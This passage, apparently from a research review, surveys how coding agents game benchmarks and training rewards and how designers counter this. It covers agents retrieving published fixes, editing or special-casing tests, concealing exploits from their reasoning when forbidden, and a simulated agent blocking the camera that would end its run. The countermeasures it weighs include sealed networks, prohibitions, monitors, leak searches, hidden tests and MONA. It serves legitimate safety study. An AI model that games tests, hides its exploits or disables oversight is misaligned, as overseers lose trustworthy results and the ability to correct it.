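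These results show agents attempting shortcuts that don't work. Gui didn't run the tasks in an unsealed environment, so the study can't show whether sealing it changed how often agents attempted shortcuts. He chose tasks hard enough to provoke gaming and reports whether a behavior appeared in any of three runs, so the results don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary work. The study excludes OpenAI's GPT models and the Qwen models. Gui argues that the agents learned this behavior in training environments that leaked answers, which is plausible, but he didn't train a model to test it.

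Gui's result for Opus 4.8 conflicts with Cursor's. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the gaming that users reported earlier, but Jain found that Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in most of its successful runs. The blocked network can't fully explain the difference, because Gui also counted failed attempts to use it. Perhaps Opus 4.8 behaves differently when it can only propose a solution, or the instructions or reasoning settings mattered. Nobody has run both tests under the same conditions.

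### Telling agents not to look

Agents keep attempting exploits after a route is closed, so designers might try to change what the agents attempt. Ludwig and colleagues added instructions that asked for an original solution, listed the prohibited sources and warned that evaluators would discard any solution based on outside help.

The instruction reduced successful shortcuts more than closing the network did. With the network open, the judges' figure fell from 79.2% to 8.9% for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and from 71.2% to 4.2% for GLM-5.3-Flash. Unlike a network block, an instruction can also discourage agents from using their memory.

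The judges probably missed some of the remaining gaming. On the 100 tasks that people checked, the judges found 10 successful shortcuts under the new instructions with the network open, while people found 33. When the researchers also closed the network, people found only 11. The instruction clearly helped, since people had found 88 without it, but combining it with a closed network worked better. (The researchers favored tasks where results differed between conditions, so these counts don't represent the whole benchmark.)

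The effect of an instruction also depends on the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2026) changed the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the task description. For example, the description might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. An agent can pass only by violating the description, so the pass rate measures how often agents game the tests.

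On short programming problems, telling GPT-5 to stop and report a faulty test reduced its gaming rate from 92% to 1%. With the same instruction, the older model o3 still had a rate of 33%. On larger repair tasks, stricter wording reduced the rate only from 66% to 54% for GPT-5 and from 55% to 50% for Claude Opus 4.1.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when training rewards an agent for disobeying its instructions. They trained four small open models on programming problems the models could rarely solve. The instructions described three ways to trick the test software, and some versions prohibited using them. However, most of the reward depended on whether the test software reported a pass, and a smaller part on whether the model set out its reasoning in the required format.

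Instructions that prohibited exploits delayed gaming and reduced it modestly, but all four models still learned it. They passed the flawed tests increasingly often, but their passes in a stricter test stayed near zero. An instruction makes an agent less likely to try an exploit at first, but each success makes the agent more likely to try it again. The instructions also revealed to the models which exploits existed, and designers can't entirely avoid this when they list prohibited methods.

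The prohibition also changed how some models described their exploits. When the instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited gaming, the smaller of two Qwen models openly described the exploit in its reasoning in 98% of gaming runs. Under a plain prohibition, it left out the exploit in 78% of gaming runs and presented it as legitimate in the rest. The larger Qwen model usually left it out even without a prohibition, while a Gemma model still described it openly in 89% of gaming runs when gaming was prohibited. Other research has found that penalizing models for revealing gaming in their reasoning can teach them to hide it.

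### Penalizing detected shortcuts

If rewards for gaming can overcome a prohibition, an obvious remedy is to remove those rewards, as the Qwen team did in *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026). Before adding penalties, the team had already cleaned the histories and closed the network for tasks that didn't need it.

The team first checked which shortcuts still helped agents pass the tests. Agents searched the project's history in 21% of training runs, but those runs passed slightly less often than average (57%, compared with 60%). Agents retrieved an existing solution in only 4% of runs, but 72% of those passed. Evidently, cleaning had made searching the history ineffective, but retrieving a solution still helped. Training would be expected to favor retrieval, although the comparison can't separate a shortcut's effect from the difficulty of the tasks on which agents use it.

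During training, a monitor checked the commands, network connections and file changes in each run against a list of suspicious patterns, and penalized runs that matched. Periodically, an AI reviewer examined a sample of runs for new kinds of shortcut, and the team added these to the list so that the monitor could adapt as the agent changed.

The team compared models trained with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. The table shows average percentages of runs:

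| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed and flagged | 28.57 | 0.56 |
| Passed and not flagged ("clean") | 40.22 | 60.53 |
| All passes | 68.79 | 61.09 |

The total pass rate fell by about 8 points, but clean passes rose by about 20. In the run without a monitor, clean performance dropped sharply late in training, while the total pass rate could stay high. If the team hadn't counted clean passes separately, it might have mistaken the growing use of shortcuts for progress.

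However, a run counts as "clean" if the monitor used in training didn't flag it, so runs that use a shortcut the monitor doesn't recognize also count as clean. If a third of the clean passes from the model trained with the monitor used such shortcuts, and none from the model trained without it did, the whole improvement would disappear. Nothing suggests that the share is that high, and the reviewer's repeated searches make it less likely. But the team doesn't report a check by people or by a monitor that wasn't used in training.

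Some of the 20-point rise probably comes from agents doing honest work that they had previously skipped, so the rise also doesn't mean that they became able to solve that many more tasks. Without a monitor, an agent may look up a fix for a bug that it could have repaired itself, and the count then excludes that task.

The same paper describes an exploit that the team blocked by changing how it measured success. An AI judge scored web pages by looking at their code and screenshots, and agents learned to write longer and longer code because this raised the score. The team replaced this judge with one that scores the page after software has clicked through it in a browser. Code length then stayed stable, and the agents' test scores improved.

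### Looking for leaks before training

*MiMo-V2.6* describes an attempt to find exploits before the agent uses them, whereas a monitor has to recognize them afterward. Xiaomi's team cleaned its training environments, then had a separate agent search them for ways to pass without doing the task. This second agent started with examples from earlier experiments and looked for new ones.

The agent found many routes that the team hadn't seen in training and had missed in its cleaning. After the team closed them, the agent found more, and this cycle continued until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment. During training, confirmed gaming stayed below 2% of runs for both models.

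The searching agent can only find leaks within its ability, so a model that becomes more capable during training may find leaks that the search missed. Xiaomi's team therefore kept auditing runs and gave no reward for confirmed gaming. It had also closed the network, told agents not to retrieve existing solutions, and included examples of corrected gaming in earlier training. The report doesn't test these measures separately, so the search alone may not explain the low rate.

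A low rate in training also doesn't show that the model has stopped looking for shortcuts. MiMo-V2.6-Flash, one of the models in Gui's sealed environment, attempted shortcuts on four of the ten tasks that didn't come from Linux, including the build task. The two results are compatible because Xiaomi counted confirmed use of leaked answers, whereas Gui counted attempts. Closing leaks may leave the model with a habit of looking for them, which would work again when a new leak appears.

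Xiaomi's team also recorded a milder way of gaming the tests. As models were trained to pass more tests, they increasingly wrote code that suppressed errors, accepted invalid inputs or included unnecessary changes in case a test required them. When a second AI grader compared the quality of passing solutions and shifted credit toward the better ones, the models tended to write smaller and more precise changes.

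### Restricting access to the tests

Agents can also pass by interfering with the tests instead of copying a fix. *ImpossibleBench* compares three levels of access to the tests. By default, agents could read and edit the test files, though they were instructed not to edit them. In the other two settings, the files were read-only or hidden.

Making test files read-only prevents an agent from changing the tests, but it can still write a program that recognizes a test and returns the expected answer, or one that tampers with how the test compares answers. The benefit therefore depends on which exploits a model uses. The restriction was particularly effective for Claude Opus 4.1, which gamed the tests mainly by editing them. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of exploits, most of which don't require editing the files.

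Hiding the tests reduced gaming to nearly zero, because an agent can't tailor its program to tests it hasn't seen. But it also lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks, evidently because agents, like programmers, use tests to find out what their code should do and whether it works. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored performance on those tasks.

### Limiting foresight

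Most of these measures require designers to know or detect the exploits they want to stop. MONA, a method Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proposed in 2025, targets exploits that take several steps, whether or not anyone can recognize them.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a run also reinforces the earlier actions that led to it. An agent can therefore learn to prepare an exploit in one step and collect the reward in a later one. MONA stops later rewards from influencing earlier actions. If r is the immediate reward and A is an overseer's approval, training at step t maximizes

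rₜ + Aₜ instead of rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂ + …

The agent can still do useful things that pay off later, but only if the overseer expects them to and approves.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and received a reward if the program passed those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were too easy. With MONA, the model was no longer rewarded for writing easy tests that helped the program pass later, and it did not learn this exploit. In a simple simulated world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the run. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera and push in more boxes, while the MONA agent pushed in one box and left the camera alone.

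MONA doesn't remove exploits that an agent can complete in a single step, or those that the overseer mistakenly approves. If the overseer bases its approval on how well actions turned out, the incentive for multi-step gaming can return. The main drawback is that the agent can't learn good long-term strategies whose value the overseer doesn't recognize.

MONA would help stop an agent from looking up published fixes only if the overseer noticed what the agent was looking for. The search would then earn no approval, even if the fix later passed the tests. But an overseer that thought the agent was just reading documentation would reward the search.

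### Comparing the results

The cases differ in what researchers measured, so the figures in this table aren't directly comparable:

| What designers restricted | What fell | What rose or remained | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later versions in the project's history (Qwen3-Coder-Next) | Access to fixes in the history | Retrieval over the network | Probably little |
| Commands that name the repository and use the network (Qwen3-Coder-Next) | Retrieval over the network | Nothing that inspectors recognized | Less access to the project's own pages |
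| History and most of the network (Claude Opus 4.8) | Pass rate, from 87.1% to 73.0% | Not measured | Probably small, since Opus 4.6 lost under a point |
| The network (Qwen3.8-Flash-Next) | Successful shortcuts, from 79.2% to 34.0% of runs | Recall from memory, from 20.7% to 33.9% | Little in prepared environments |
| Rewards for flagged shortcuts (Qwen-Turbo) | Flagged passes, from 28.57% to 0.56% | Anything the monitor missed | Clean passes rose by about 20 points |
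| Editing the tests | Changes to test files | Programs tailored to the tests | Little |
| Seeing the tests | Gaming, to nearly zero | Very little | Lower performance on solvable tasks |
| Credit from later rewards (MONA) | Multi-step gaming | Single-step gaming and mistaken approval | Strategies the overseer doesn't recognize |

Only the fourth row compares several kinds of shortcut in the same agents before and after a restriction. Those agents had already finished training, so they could use only shortcuts they already knew. Qwen3-Coder-Next kept training after its developers blocked the first shortcut, so it could learn others, but its developers did not count them.

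Closing the network seems to reduce agents' performance less than the Qwen team feared when it trained Qwen3-Coder-Next. Ludwig and colleagues' data allow a fairly direct estimate. Their strict instructions had already removed most shortcuts, so any remaining effect of closing the network should come mainly from the loss of legitimate help. Across three models and two benchmarks, closing it lowered the pass rate by at most 1.2 points in three comparisons and raised it in the other three. However, the researchers had prepared the environments in advance. An agent that must install its own software would lose much more unless designers supply the packages it needs, as Xiaomi's team did.
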